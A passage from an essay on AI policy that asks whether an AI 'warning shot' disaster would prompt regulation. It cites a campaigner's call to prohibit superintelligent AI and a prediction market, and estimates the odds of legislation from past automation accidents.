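| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Misuse | Official warnings and advice | No |
| Advanced AI in general | Neither | Bills in Congress | No |
| Advanced AI in general | Neither | Paris Call and UN proposal | No |

Some campaigners believe warning shots have already happened. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Miotti sees a series of warnings where most governments have seen separate problems with children, hackers and consumer protection, which rather supports Gwern's view.

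### Odds

Forecasts of whether an AI disaster would bring regulation are rare. Around 2022, before ChatGPT had made much of the public aware of AI, a reader of Soares's post mentioned a prediction market that gave a 7 percent chance of a prominent event making mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The market concerned researchers' opinions, which could change without any new law, and its estimate combined the chance that such an event would happen with the chance that it would persuade them.

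The record allows a rough estimate of only the second part. Of the seven well-known automation accidents compared earlier, three led to a federal statute for one industry, and none led to a law on automation across several. A standard rule for small samples adds one success and one failure to the count, which gives about a 44 percent chance of a statute for one industry and an 11 percent chance of a law covering several. These figures are probably too high for an ordinary accident, because people remember the accidents that changed the law, but they could easily be too low for a disaster that killed thousands.
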